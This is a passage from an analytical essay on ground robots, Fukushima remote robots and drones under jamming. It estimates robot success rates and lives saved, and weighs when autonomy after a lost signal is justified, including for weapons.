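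With one success in seven attempts, the best single estimate of *q* is 1/7, but it is imprecise. The probability of six failures followed by a success is (1 − *q*)⁶ × *q*, which is 5.7 per cent if *q* is 1/7, 3.7 per cent if *q* is 1/20 and 3.5 per cent if *q* is 3/10. All three values therefore fit the record reasonably well, but a *q* of 1/20 implies 19 lost robots per rescue, while a *q* of 3/10 implies only 2.3. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for *q* runs from about 0.4 to 46 per cent.

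The seven attempts also differed from one another. Four of the six lost robots belonged to neighbouring units, and an unarmoured machine might not have survived what the MAUL went through. The last attempt may have had far better odds than the first. News coverage of rescues is also biased, since a rescue that succeeds at the first try is less newsworthy and units have little reason to publicise one they abandoned.

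Other cases show how much the number of attempts can vary. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt* (2026) reports eleven. Militarnyi's *UGV MAUL with Armored Capsule Rescued Wounded Soldier* reports eight by a brigade before the medical battalion joined in, possibly during the same rescue. An attempt may also fail without the loss of a robot, such as when the operator turns back, so even a reliable value of *q* would give only an upper limit on the losses.

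### What the monthly counts add

Far more evidence comes from routine work. Trucks can no longer make supply runs near the front because Russian pilots now hunt vehicles there with so many first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they fly through an onboard camera. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counts the supply and evacuation missions that ground robots complete instead. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives the counts through October, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* adds November.

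| Month, 2026 | Completed missions | Increase on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | 449 |
| March | 9,072 | 1,112 |
| April | 11,028 | 1,956 |
| May | 14,059 | 3,031 |
| June | 16,663 | 2,604 |
| July | 19,935 | 3,272 |
| August | 25,136 | 5,201 |
| September | 28,491 | 3,355 |
| October | 31,398 | 2,907 |
| November | 31,769 | 371 |

October's total is equivalent to one completed mission every 1.4 minutes, day and night. Growth almost stopped in November, but one month of data is too little to tell whether the cause was mud, production or a lack of further demand.

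Units record the missions in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a defence technology cluster, verify them. But *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) explains that units log only successful missions and earn points for them, which they can spend on new equipment. This gives them a reason to record every successful run, and perhaps to split a long one in two. Nobody can calculate *q* from the totals because they leave out the failures.

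The totals do rule out a low success rate. If *q* were 1/7 for ordinary runs, completing October's missions would have meant losing 31,398 × 6 = 188,388 robots. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE*, a trade article, reports that Ukraine fielded 15,000 in the whole of 2025. Even a much larger fleet in 2026 could not have sustained such losses, so the rescue that took seven attempts was evidently an extreme case. At a success rate of 90 per cent, about 3,500 robots would have been lost on the same missions, and at 98 per cent about 640.

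Robots are used mostly for supply. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, according to Bidochko, roughly 95 per cent of robot tasks involve supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent involve combat. The amount the brigade's robots carried each month rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and the brigade says they now handle all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment uses robots for up to 90 per cent of deliveries. These figures come from two of the keenest adopters, which are proud of their robots and may not resemble the rest of the army.

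Robots may save more lives on supply runs than in rescues, though the saving is harder to picture. Suppose that each of the 31,398 missions in October replaced a trip by two soldiers. If each soldier had a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying on a trip, the robots prevented about 63 deaths that month (31,398 × 2 × 0.001). If the risk was one in ten thousand, they prevented about six. Both risks are invented, and the estimate depends heavily on the real one, which armies seldom publish. Soldiers on foot would also have made fewer trips, or more trips with smaller loads.

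If an army can't replace the robots it loses, it may have to put people back at risk. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the Ukrainian claim that such losses are forcing Russia to send troops and armour on supply runs again. A shortage could plausibly have this effect, but the figure of over 4,000 is doubtful. The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally, which goes back to 2022, stood at only 3,213 on 23 November. A hit need not destroy a robot, and different offices may count differently, but a total for eleven months should not exceed one for nearly five years.

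### How operators steer these robots

People steer nearly all of these machines from a distance. Reuters journalists visited NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that specialises in using ground robots in combat, for *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published in The Jerusalem Post. They watched operators in a command centre in the Kharkiv region use hand-held controllers and black-and-white video to fire a robot's machine gun into a line of trees. Sandboxx's *Drone rescues Ukrainian soldier stranded for 33 days behind enemy lines* also describes the MAUL as human-controlled.

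Remote control is harder here than in rubble because the vehicles are fast. During the 64-kilometre rescue, the MAUL reached 29 kilometres per hour. At that speed, with a total delay of one second, it would have travelled about 8 metres before a correction took effect.

Software performs some of the robots' functions. A Ukrainian soldier interviewed by Asia Times described a delivery robot that switches automatically to the best link among its 16 connection points, although heavy jamming can still cut it off. The Bizon-L, a tracked robot that carries up to 300 kilograms, has six communication channels, including mobile data, Wi-Fi and Starlink, according to *“Bizon” enters the battlefield* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of coast that commandos had raided in person two years earlier. The robot's gun had an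 AI-assisted targeting system, according to Bidochko.

Claims that the robots drive themselves need more caution. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) describes a tactic in which heavy drones drop ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then begin "autonomous" movement towards set targets. "Autonomous" could mean anything from following a few map coordinates to choosing a route round an obstacle. TechUkraine's *The Heavyweights of the Last Mile* (2026), which promotes the industry to investors, also describes moving 700 kilograms "autonomously" over 100 kilometres.

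In March 2026, a remotely operated Bizon robot evacuated a casualty near Pokrovsk along a route that commanders had judged too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip, about 12 kilometres each way, took 12 hours. An FPV drone struck the robot and it briefly lost communications, but Bidochko reports that the casualty survived. Onboard software that could hold a course through the interruption might have shortened the time under fire, but no crew in the vehicle would have been at risk with or without it.

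### The assault by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots had attacked positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to the channels' account in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. The channels attributed the attack to the Third Army Corps.

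The attack appears to have failed. The Russian channels said that reconnaissance spotted the robots and that drones then stopped them by ramming them or dropping munitions. Defenders have an obvious motive to report repelling a large attack, but Ukrainian outlets have not contested the outcome, and Axe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that "the Russian drones won this time".

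24 Канал stressed that no Ukrainian infantryman took part, so none died. How many lives the robots saved depends on what would have happened without them. If 28 soldiers would have attacked and failed, and half would have died, the robots saved 14 lives. If the commander would never have sent infantry across that ground, the robots saved nobody, and the corps lost up to 28 machines without advancing. How easy it is to order such an attack is part of the ethical dispute about robots in war.

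Smaller robot assaults have succeeded. The Third Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers surrendered when a second robot approached their wrecked dugout, and that it used no infantry and suffered no losses (Defense One, 2026). In May 2026, according to 24 Канал, the 100th Mechanized Brigade used three robots in a local assault, one as a distraction and another to deliver 300 kilograms of explosives to a shelter. The reported cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because Ukrainian units publicise the assaults that worked and Russian channels publicised the one that failed.

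Even a robot that reaches the enemy may need people to follow it. Reuters found that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, wants ground robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. They seem more likely to achieve that by taking over from soldiers who carry ammunition than from those who storm trenches.

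### The American claim about bomb-disposal robots

Armies made claims about lives saved long before the war in Ukraine. In 2002, American troops in Afghanistan began using the Packbot, the model that rescue teams had turned down in New York, and similar robots became essential for disabling improvised bombs in Iraq. In *Fighting Remote*, from the National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS), the Army product manager Bryan McVeigh estimated that robots had saved "more than 2,400 lives". He based this on about 893 robots that had been blown up, each of which the Army equated with three soldiers' lives.

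Multiplying 893 by three gives 2,679. The more serious problem is the factor of three, for which McVeigh offered no evidence. It is correct only if three soldiers would have died each time a bomb destroyed a robot, had the robot not been there. But a bomb-disposal team without a robot may blow up the device from a distance, wait or close the road instead of walking up to it. Teams also send robots into danger they would not accept for themselves, so some of the 893 explosions happened only because a robot was available.

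A better estimate would multiply the number of destroyed robots by the share of cases in which someone would have gone in person, the number of people who would have gone, and their chance of dying. If one technician would have gone in half of the cases and died in half of those, the 893 destroyed robots saved about 223 lives (893 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5). These inputs are as unsupported as McVeigh's but not obviously less reasonable, and they reduce the estimate by more than 90%.

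Counting wrecked robots also misses the ones that came back. A robot that disarms a hundred bombs undamaged may spare technicians more risk than one destroyed by its first bomb, yet it adds nothing to McVeigh's total. The saving could therefore be higher or lower than 2,400. Ukraine's mission counts include the successes but leave out the losses. A reliable estimate needs both, along with a record of what people did on similar tasks before they had robots.

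### When the robot carries a casualty

The expected-loss formula counts every failure as a lost machine and another try. This is correct when an evacuation robot is travelling empty to pick someone up, but on the way back it carries a person, who could also be hurt or killed if it fails.

Suppose an empty robot reaches the casualty one time in five, and a loaded one gets home five times in seven. The overall success rate is 1/5 × 5/7 = 1/7, the same as before. The commander should expect to lose four robots before one reaches the casualty, who then faces a two-in-seven chance that the robot fails on the way home. If the outward trip were safe and all the danger lay on the return, the overall rate could still be 1/7, but the robot would fail with the casualty aboard six times out of seven. The value of *q* alone does not distinguish the loss of several empty robots from a single failure that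 kills the casualty.

In one such failure, an FPV drone hit a robot carrying a wounded soldier 4 kilometres into its return journey, at the second attempt. UNITED24 Media's *Wounded Ukrainian Soldier Survives FPV Strike Thanks to Armored Evacuation Bot* reports that the capsule saved him from further injury, but soldiers from a neighbouring unit had to come and get him out. A mission that had needed no crew now put rescuers in the open, near a vehicle that a drone had just found. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian forces also target evacuation robots with drones and artillery.

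An evacuation robot therefore needs armour, a reliable communications link and perhaps the ability to keep moving if the link fails, all of which make it more expensive. The commander might reasonably send a cheap robot ahead to test the route and keep the evacuation robot for the casualty.

### The people who remain exposed

Some soldiers have to stay near the robots even when nobody rides in them. Mechanics prepare NC13's machines in a workshop close to the front, and other soldiers load the cargo and collect it at the far end. When a robot gets stuck, whoever is nearest may have to help. In Vovchansk in December 2025, an evacuation robot on its way to a soldier who had held his position for 275 days ended up in a crater. According to Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone*, men from a nearby mortar unit pushed it out.

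The calculation can include deaths among operators, mechanics and helpers. If each robot trip, successful or not, causes *g* such deaths on average, then an average of *g*/*q* people die for each success, because a success takes 1/*q* trips. With *q* = 1/7 and a high *g* of 0.01, that is 0.07 deaths, compared with twelve for the crews in the first example. Counting these deaths hardly changes the answer for a dangerous rescue. It matters more on routine runs, where the soldiers the robot replaced might have faced a risk of only one in a thousand.

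Autonomy could reduce some of this exposure. A robot that recognised a crater and drove round it would not have needed the mortar crew. But the mechanics would have more sensors and software to repair, possibly under fire.

Soldiers may also take risks to save the robot itself. People who work with the same machine for months can grow attached to it, name it and be reluctant to lose it, which would defeat the purpose of an expendable robot. At least one of the Ukrainians quoted by Reuters claims no such attachment: "we don't need to feel for them. It's a hunk of iron". But that person's unit loads some of its robots with explosives and sends them off to blow up, and an operator whose robot has brought home several friends may feel differently.

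It is hard to tell whether soldiers recover a robot out of attachment or because it is worth recovering. Near Pokrovsk, the 25th Separate Airborne Brigade sent a ground robot out at night, under heavy drone activity, to recover another that was damaged. TechUkraine takes this as a sign that units now regard their robots as high-value assets. A brigade can want an expensive vehicle back without feeling any affection for it, and this one risked a second robot rather than a person. The mortar crew in Vovchansk did leave cover for a robot, but a wounded soldier was waiting for it. Soldiers would be showing attachment if they risked their lives for an empty robot that their unit could easily replace. A commander who expects this can forbid such recoveries before the mission starts.

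### Whether autonomy makes a robot too costly to lose

Sceptics of autonomy sometimes argue that its sensors and computers would turn a cheap robot into one that commanders dare not lose. But if the same equipment also prevents losses, a dearer robot can be cheaper to use. A robot with price *P* and success rate *q* costs *P* × (1 − *q*)/*q* in lost machines for each success. If autonomy raises the success rate to *r*, the most that a unit can pay for the improved robot without spending more on losses is

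*P* × [*r*/(1 − *r*)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

| Success rate without autonomy | Success rate with autonomy | Highest price increase that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 1/4 | 100 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 95 per cent | 111 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 91 per cent | 12 per cent |

For a robot with an illustrative price of $10,000, autonomy equipment could add $11,100 to the price and still break even if it halved the failures on supply runs, but only about $1,200 if it prevented one failure in ten. The cost argument against autonomy is therefore strong where autonomy seldom prevents a loss, and weak where robots often fail for a reason that software can fix, such as a broken radio link.

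The cost of losing a robot varies widely. Robot Today mentions Chinese robot dogs at $3,000 and an American Robotic Combat Vehicle, since cancelled, at $3 million. The dogs already contain a fair amount of automation, because no operator could balance a walking machine by moving each leg by hand. The combat vehicle would presumably still have been very expensive if a person had driven it with a joystick. Neither price isolates the cost of the parts that let a robot navigate on its own, but together they suggest that a robot's size and purpose affect its price much more than whether software moves it.

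The cost also depends on which function the software takes over. Switching automatically between radio links needs little beyond the radios. Stopping at the edge of a hole needs a sensor that can detect the hole, and mapping a ruined building needs better sensors and more computing.

Ukraine may be limited more by the number of robots it can get than by money. Reuters reported that factories do not produce enough ground robots for units to send them in swarms, as they do with aerial drones. If a scarce part delays production, a unit may get eight capable robots instead of ten simple ones, and soldiers will have to walk the routes that the missing two would have covered. The part may still be worth fitting to an evacuation robot, even if it never saves enough machines to cover its cost, because it also protects the person in the capsule.

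## Cables, relays and onboard autonomy when the signal fails

Loss of signal is a reason to give a robot autonomy only where other remedies, such as cables and relays, don't reach far enough, break too easily or are too slow. Advocates of autonomy often start from cases where a robot stops when its radio fails, which can strand a wounded soldier or end a search. Some of the other remedies would keep the robot working and leave the operator in full control.

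### Why links fail

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so in open air doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Obstacles weaken it further, and their effects multiply. If one reinforced wall lets through a tenth of the power, two walls let through a hundredth and three a thousandth. Real losses vary with the material and the frequency, but this multiplication is why a robot can work well in one room and lose contact a few metres into the next. Live video usually fails before steering because it needs far more data than joystick commands, so for a while the operator may be able to drive the robot without seeing where it is going.

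In war, an enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the frequencies it uses. Whether commands get through depends on how strong the operator's signal is compared with the noise. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 20 times closer, so in open air its noise arrives 20² = 400 times stronger than the commands. An attacking drone therefore tends to lose contact near the end of its flight, when it is far from its operator and close to the defenders.

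Jammers can also block satellite navigation, leaving a robot unable to determine its position even though its operator may still have a picture. Buildings can block the signals too. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* contains the 2011 diary of S.H., an anonymous robot operator at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. S.H. switched his robot on outdoors so that it could receive satellite signals, but he couldn't rely on its compass directions once it was inside.

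### The range of responses

The table lists the main responses, starting with those that leave the operator most control.

| Response | What the operator still controls | Main cost | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Everything | Limited range, and a line to manage behind the robot | The cable snags, snaps or gets crushed |
| Relay robots or a satellite link | Everything, while every link holds | Extra machines, or dependence on whoever runs the satellites | One relay fails, or a roof blocks the satellite |
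| Stopping until contact returns | Nothing for now, but the robot starts nothing new | Time, battery and exposure to danger | Contact never returns, and the robot may block the route |
| Returning towards the last good signal | Nothing on the way, but everything once contact resumes | An interrupted task, and sensors to find the way back | The robot loses its position, or the route has closed |
| Finishing the task alone | Only the orders given beforehand | More sensors and software, and no chance to change the orders | The scene no longer matches the orders |

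Stopping is the simplest behaviour to program and usually the safest for people nearby, but the battery limits how long a robot can wait. S.H.'s robots ran for about four hours on a full battery. One that had driven in for an hour could wait at most two hours and still have an hour's charge left to drive out.

Radiation also limits how long a robot can wait for its signal to return. In *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power*, Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues found in tests that a different robot's electronics worked for more than 100 hours at 100 milligrays per hour, a total dose of 10 grays. In unit 1, S.H. measured a hot spot of about 3.2 sieverts per hour, which for gamma radiation is roughly 3.2 grays per hour. A robot that stopped there to wait would absorb the tested dose in about three hours.

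Returning avoids this, and the robot only needs to back up to the last place where it had a signal so the operator can decide what to do next. This takes modest autonomy because the robot retraces ground it has just covered, but it still has to know where that ground is. Tracks that slip on gravel can make its position estimate wrong, and a robot on a cable may reverse over its own line.

### Cables and relays at Fukushima in 2011

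The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors, and hydrogen explosions seriously damaged three reactor buildings. Japanese researchers adapted a tracked rescue robot called Quince to inspect the buildings. They could not test its radio there, so they tested it at Hamaoka, a similar nuclear plant. As they had expected, the tests showed that no robust wireless link would be possible inside, so they fitted a cable before delivering Quince on 20 June.

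Two American Packbots had been inside since mid-April. S.H.'s team first drove them by radio, but the link was unreliable, and the officials in charge asked the operators to try cables on the stairs. The team fitted a reel that automatically wound and unwound about 300 metres of optical fibre. This solved the radio problem, but the operators now had to drive the robot up the stairs backwards, turn it round on cramped landings and keep its tracks off the fibre, all while wearing several layers of gloves.

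The team also used the Packbots as a pair. One pulled a network cable into the building and served as a radio base for the other, which went deeper. Such a chain works only if every link works, so if each of *n* links works independently with probability *p*, the whole chain works with probability *pⁿ*. Three links at 95 per cent each give 0.95³, or about 86 per cent.

On 23 June, a man in a four-ton truck removed the traffic cones that protected the cable, ignored requests to stop and drove over it several times. The transmission cut out two or three times, but the cable survived because it lay on mud and ash. S.H. wrote that if it had broken, both robots would have been stranded in a highly radioactive area and lost.

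Poor communications also kept the operators close to the danger. The plant had no network for controlling the robots from far away, so at unit 3 the operators drove them from a shielded 15-ton truck nearby. A longer, sturdier link would have reduced their exposure, as would robots that could work alone for longer. For at least one task, the robot may not have been worth using. Quince could not install a water gauge because the gauge's cable wouldn't unroll properly, while workers from another company had already installed one by hand. S.H. noted that installing it by hand was faster and exposed the workers to little radiation.

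### The robots left inside and the driver who declined help

In October 2011, Quince's cable snagged during a survey and stranded the robot on the third floor of unit 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The two robots that continued the work had fully automatic cable winding, but an operator still drove them.

Laursen's *Robot to Human* describes a driver at Fukushima who refused to use a ground robot's autonomous navigation and got the robot tangled in its own network cable. The story resembles Quince's, but Laursen does not name the robot. It may have been another machine, since Nuclear Engineering International's detailed description of Quince mentions no autonomous navigation.

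Geert-Jan Kruijff of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence concluded that rescuers must learn to trust their robots. The tangled cable is weak evidence for this, because the driver's refusal to use the navigation software caused the accident only if the software would have managed the cable better. Software that steers round obstacles does not necessarily keep track of a cable behind the robot, and if it doesn't, it can tangle the cable as easily as a person can.

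Kruijff also had evidence from a trial he had consulted on, held in Montelibretti, Italy. Teams of firefighters sent a robot into a smoke-filled road tunnel containing overturned motorcycles and spilled pallets. The robot could find its own way through while the firefighters watched the video for victims, but they usually took manual control within a few metres. The drivers' voices rose in pitch, a sign of stress. Kruijff thought they should have concentrated on the search, though Laursen acknowledges that their driving may have improved the robot's performance.

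More robots were left in the plant in later years. In April 2015, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent a shape-changing robot into the containment vessel around the unit 1 reactor. It stalled about two-thirds of the way through its first mission, and TEPCO gave up trying to recover it (IBTimes UK, *Hitachi GE robot snake in Fukushima Daiichi*). The loss was tolerable because the robot had already sent back useful data. But a disabled robot can obstruct the next one (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022, *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*), so even an expendable robot should ideally be able to get out of the way.

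Chiou and his co-authors took part in a five-day exercise held by KHG, Germany's nuclear emergency organisation. More than a decade after Fukushima, KHG's robots had no autonomous functions. Operators drove them by radio, cable or both, and KHG extended the radio's range with a relay on a heavy tracked robot and a 34-metre mast on a truck. The operators struggled even though the links held. The main task took about 65 minutes on average, and two of the three trainee operators needed guidance from a colleague standing near the robot, who would have had to stay outside in a real emergency. Chiou and his colleagues recommend variable autonomy, mainly to relieve the operator.

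### Remote work at Fukushima in 2026

At unit 3, TEPCO still relies on radio relays. The only usable opening into the containment vessel is about 140 millimetres across, according to TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026). The company sent in a crawler 130 millimetres in diameter. It carried a radio relay and a landing pad for two drones (TEPCO, 2026). Each drone weighed 95 grams, and the first flights lasted about eight minutes, according to World Nuclear News' *Mini drones used to explore Fukushima 3 reactor*.

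TEPCO made 21 flights over 11 days in March. If each lasted eight minutes, the drones spent less than three hours in the air. TEPCO (2026) found that reception was poor on the opposite side of the reactor vessel from the radio and that fog limited visibility to about 3 metres. Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026) reports that the drones' footage nevertheless revealed a hole up to 3 metres wide in the bottom of the vessel, probably where molten fuel had burned through 14 centimetres of steel. TEPCO plans to remove debris through the hole.

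Automation has gone further at unit 2. On 2 October, TEPCO began inserting a robotic arm for an investigation that should take about half a year, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), the 22-metre arm follows movement programs that TEPCO developed through repeated tests on full-size models of the entry pipe. Operators in a remote control centre run the programs and control the arm with a mouse while checking its joint angles, the camera pictures and a virtual model of the surroundings.

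The rehearsed programs keep people further from the reactor than an earlier telescopic device did, because workers had to adjust that device's position by hand on site. ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample* reports that the earlier device also took a week to reach the debris and another to come out.

In tests, the program and the virtual model could bring the new arm back even after all its cameras had stopped, although the gap around it in the pipe is only 10 to 20 millimetres. This works because the pipe doesn't move and TEPCO knows its exact shape, whereas nobody can rehearse a route through rubble that has just fallen.

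Hardware can also fail despite rehearsal. During earlier checks, water in a cable connector caused a communications error, which TEPCO fixed with sealant (TEPCO, 2026). In July, the brake on one of the arm's joints would not release. The cameras cannot withstand all the radiation they would receive during the planned work, so a second robot, which has two arms, has to replace them during the work. If the arm gets stuck and nothing else frees it, TEPCO would consider cutting it away.

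Much of the other work at the plant is still done by ordinary remote control. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) describes a remotely controlled crane lifting fuel from unit 2's storage pool, where radiation reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts per hour. At the higher rate, a worker would receive 20 millisieverts, a widely used limit on average yearly dose, in four hours.

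The Japanese government and TEPCO now want to add AI-controlled robots. Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that they planned to set up a consortium by the end of the year to discuss how to use them. Separately, the economy ministry plans to allocate about 400 billion yen in related funding. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. The stated reason is that radiation prevents people from entering, but remotely controlled robots can also do the work without sending people in.

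The size of the cleanup is a better reason for autonomy. The three reactors hold 880 tons of debris (Ida, 2026, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*), and TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total. It doesn't plan to start large-scale removal from unit 3 until fiscal 2037. Robots that could work for long periods without an operator's constant attention might speed this up, if TEPCO can get them through the openings.

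### Fibre-optic drones over Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use a cable, as S.H.'s team did on the stairs. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass fibre as it flies. The fibre carries the video and commands, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam and the operator can see and steer until the end of the flight. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that these drones make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Russian forces stepped up their own use in November, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

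The main drawback of fibre is limited range, because a longer fibre weighs more and leaves less capacity for everything else. *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a small drone that flies 6 kilometres on fibre. *Нові FPV-дрони "Української бронетехніки" дістають ворона на відстані до 25 кілометрів* (24 Kanal, 2026) gives a range of up to 25 kilometres for two much larger models. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that reels of up to 100 kilometres are on sale in Russia, but a reel's length doesn't show that a drone can fly that far. A fibre that long is also more likely to catch on a tree or snap, and a break cuts the drone off from its operator just as radio jamming does.

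The National Guard's figure is strong evidence against the claim that jamming leaves armies no choice but autonomy. Under heavy jamming, this force turned mostly to fibre-optic drones, which a person still steers. But the figure covers only one part of Ukraine's forces, and it counts drones used, not targets hit. Price and supply may also have influenced the choice. Fibre also doesn't ease the shortage of operators, since each drone still needs a pilot for its whole flight.

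### Holding a target after contact is lost

Alternatively, software can finish an attack that a person began. The operator finds and marks a target in the camera feed, and the software keeps the drone heading towards it if the link fails. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

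This kind of guidance can rescue only the attacks that fail at a particular point. Let *h* be the share of drones that hit their target under the operator's control. Let *j* be the share that lose contact after the operator has marked a target, and *g* the share of those that the software then brings to the target. The overall hit rate is

*h* + *j* × *g*

With invented values of *h* = 30 per cent, *j* = 40 per cent and *g* = 50 per cent, guidance would raise the hit rate from 30 to 50 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the drones lost contact at that stage (*j* = 5 per cent), it would add just 2.5 percentage points. Guidance can therefore have a high success rate but add few hits overall, because that rate excludes drones that crashed, ran out of battery or lost contact before anyone had found a target. Guidance would also add little with a reliable fibre, which brings *j* close to zero.

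A drone that holds a target a person chose is not autonomous in the sense of selecting its own targets, but nobody can call it off once it loses contact. At 25 metres per second, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from a vehicle arrives 12 seconds later. A civilian could walk up to the vehicle in that time without the operator knowing or being able to react. Soldiers accept a similar delay when they fire an artillery shell, which they can't recall either. If the drone loses its link 30 kilometres away, it arrives 20 minutes later, when the person's judgement may be badly out of date.

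The software can also lose the marked object behind smoke or a building and lock onto a similar one when the view clears. The drone would then attack something that no person chose, even though its designers did not intend it to select targets. A drone that breaks off its attack when the match becomes too uncertain would avoid some of these errors but would also miss more of the right targets.

### The strike on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

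A weapon that finds and picks its own target needs no link at any stage. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, and that some of its designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. She also reports that drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December.

In a daylight attack on Kyiv, one drone hit the city centre in the late afternoon, close to the German Embassy's entrance, and falling debris set cars on fire. Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing at least 6* (2026) gives the mayor's count of six dead and 34 injured. Shandra's *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (2026) reports that the toll later rose to nine dead.

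The term "autonomous guidance" doesn't specify which decisions the drones made themselves. They may have navigated on their own to locations that Russian planners had picked before launch, as cruise missiles have done for decades. They may also have used cameras to home in on a particular building, or chosen among the objects they detected. Kryzhanivska attributes the last ability to some Russian designs, but not specifically to the drones that hit Kyiv. Ukraine's Air Force counted 52 jet-powered drones among the 77 that Russia launched the night before, according to Rannou (2026), in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*, but a jet engine makes a drone faster and harder to shoot down without affecting which decisions it can make.

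Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia is using Kyiv as a testing range. By his count, Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against the city in daylight within 48 hours. He thinks the attacks served to calibrate the AI that guides the drones by camera in the final stage, and that Russia then used civilians' footage to assess the damage. Such a test could explain why Russia attacked in daylight even though, as Kryzhanivska notes, these drones are more effective at night. But Luzghin also sees the attacks as a way to intimidate people, which would explain the timing without any test. Software recovered from wreckage would be better evidence of testing than the hour of the attacks.

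### How much a lost signal can justify

Rescue robots should generally be built to return automatically when they lose signal. Their operators have already given them their instructions, the route back is usually the best-known part of the building, and the worst result of a mistake will probably be the loss of the robot. The main exception is where movement itself is dangerous, such as beside a shock-sensitive explosive or on a slab above a survivor. There, the robot should stop and wait.

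Finishing the task alone is justified less often. A robot mapping an empty building can carry on, since people need the map only afterwards. A robot searching for survivors can keep recording, but it should restore contact once it finds something that may change the plan. A robot should wait for the operator before shifting rubble or moving a person.

With weapons, the same reasoning needs an estimate of harm. Suppose that the software completes a share *c* of the attacks it continues after losing contact, that it hits a wrong target in a share *m*, and that a wrong attack is *w* times as bad as a correct one is good. Continuing does more good than breaking off only if

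*c* > *m* × *w*

With *c* = 80 per cent and *w* = 20, the share of cases in which the software hits the wrong target, *m*, must be below 4 per cent. With *w* = 100, it must be below 0.8 per cent. People will disagree about *w*, and *m* depends on how well machines recognise objects. But *m* should be much lower when the software has to follow a tank that a person marked ten seconds earlier than when it has to find a tank by itself in a village. Jamming is therefore a fairly strong military reason to let the software follow a target already chosen by a person for the last short stretch of the flight, but that reason weakens the longer the drone flies out of contact.

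Jamming is a much weaker reason for letting the machine choose its target. It can prevent a person from choosing, but it doesn't make the software's choice more accurate. An army that loses contact before anyone has marked a target can bring the drone back, let it crash in an empty field or send another one controlled through a fibre-optic cable. It will lose drones and miss opportunities to attack, and some soldiers will die because of those missed opportunities. Advocates of autonomous weapons have to show that the software chooses well enough to justify the risk to everyone else in the area.

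Letting a drone select its own targets whenever it loses contact also means that enemy jamming determines when and where it does so. Defenders often place jammers around the things they most want to protect, which in a city may be next to homes and hospitals. The drone would then be most likely to act alone where a wrong choice could kill the most civilians.

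## One person supervising many robots

The strongest practical argument for autonomy is the shortage of operators. Cables and relays can keep an operator in control of a robot, but they don't relieve that shortage. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) note in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* that critical missions still typically assign an operator or a whole team to each robot, although much of the research assumes that one person controls several.

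### How fan-out is calculated

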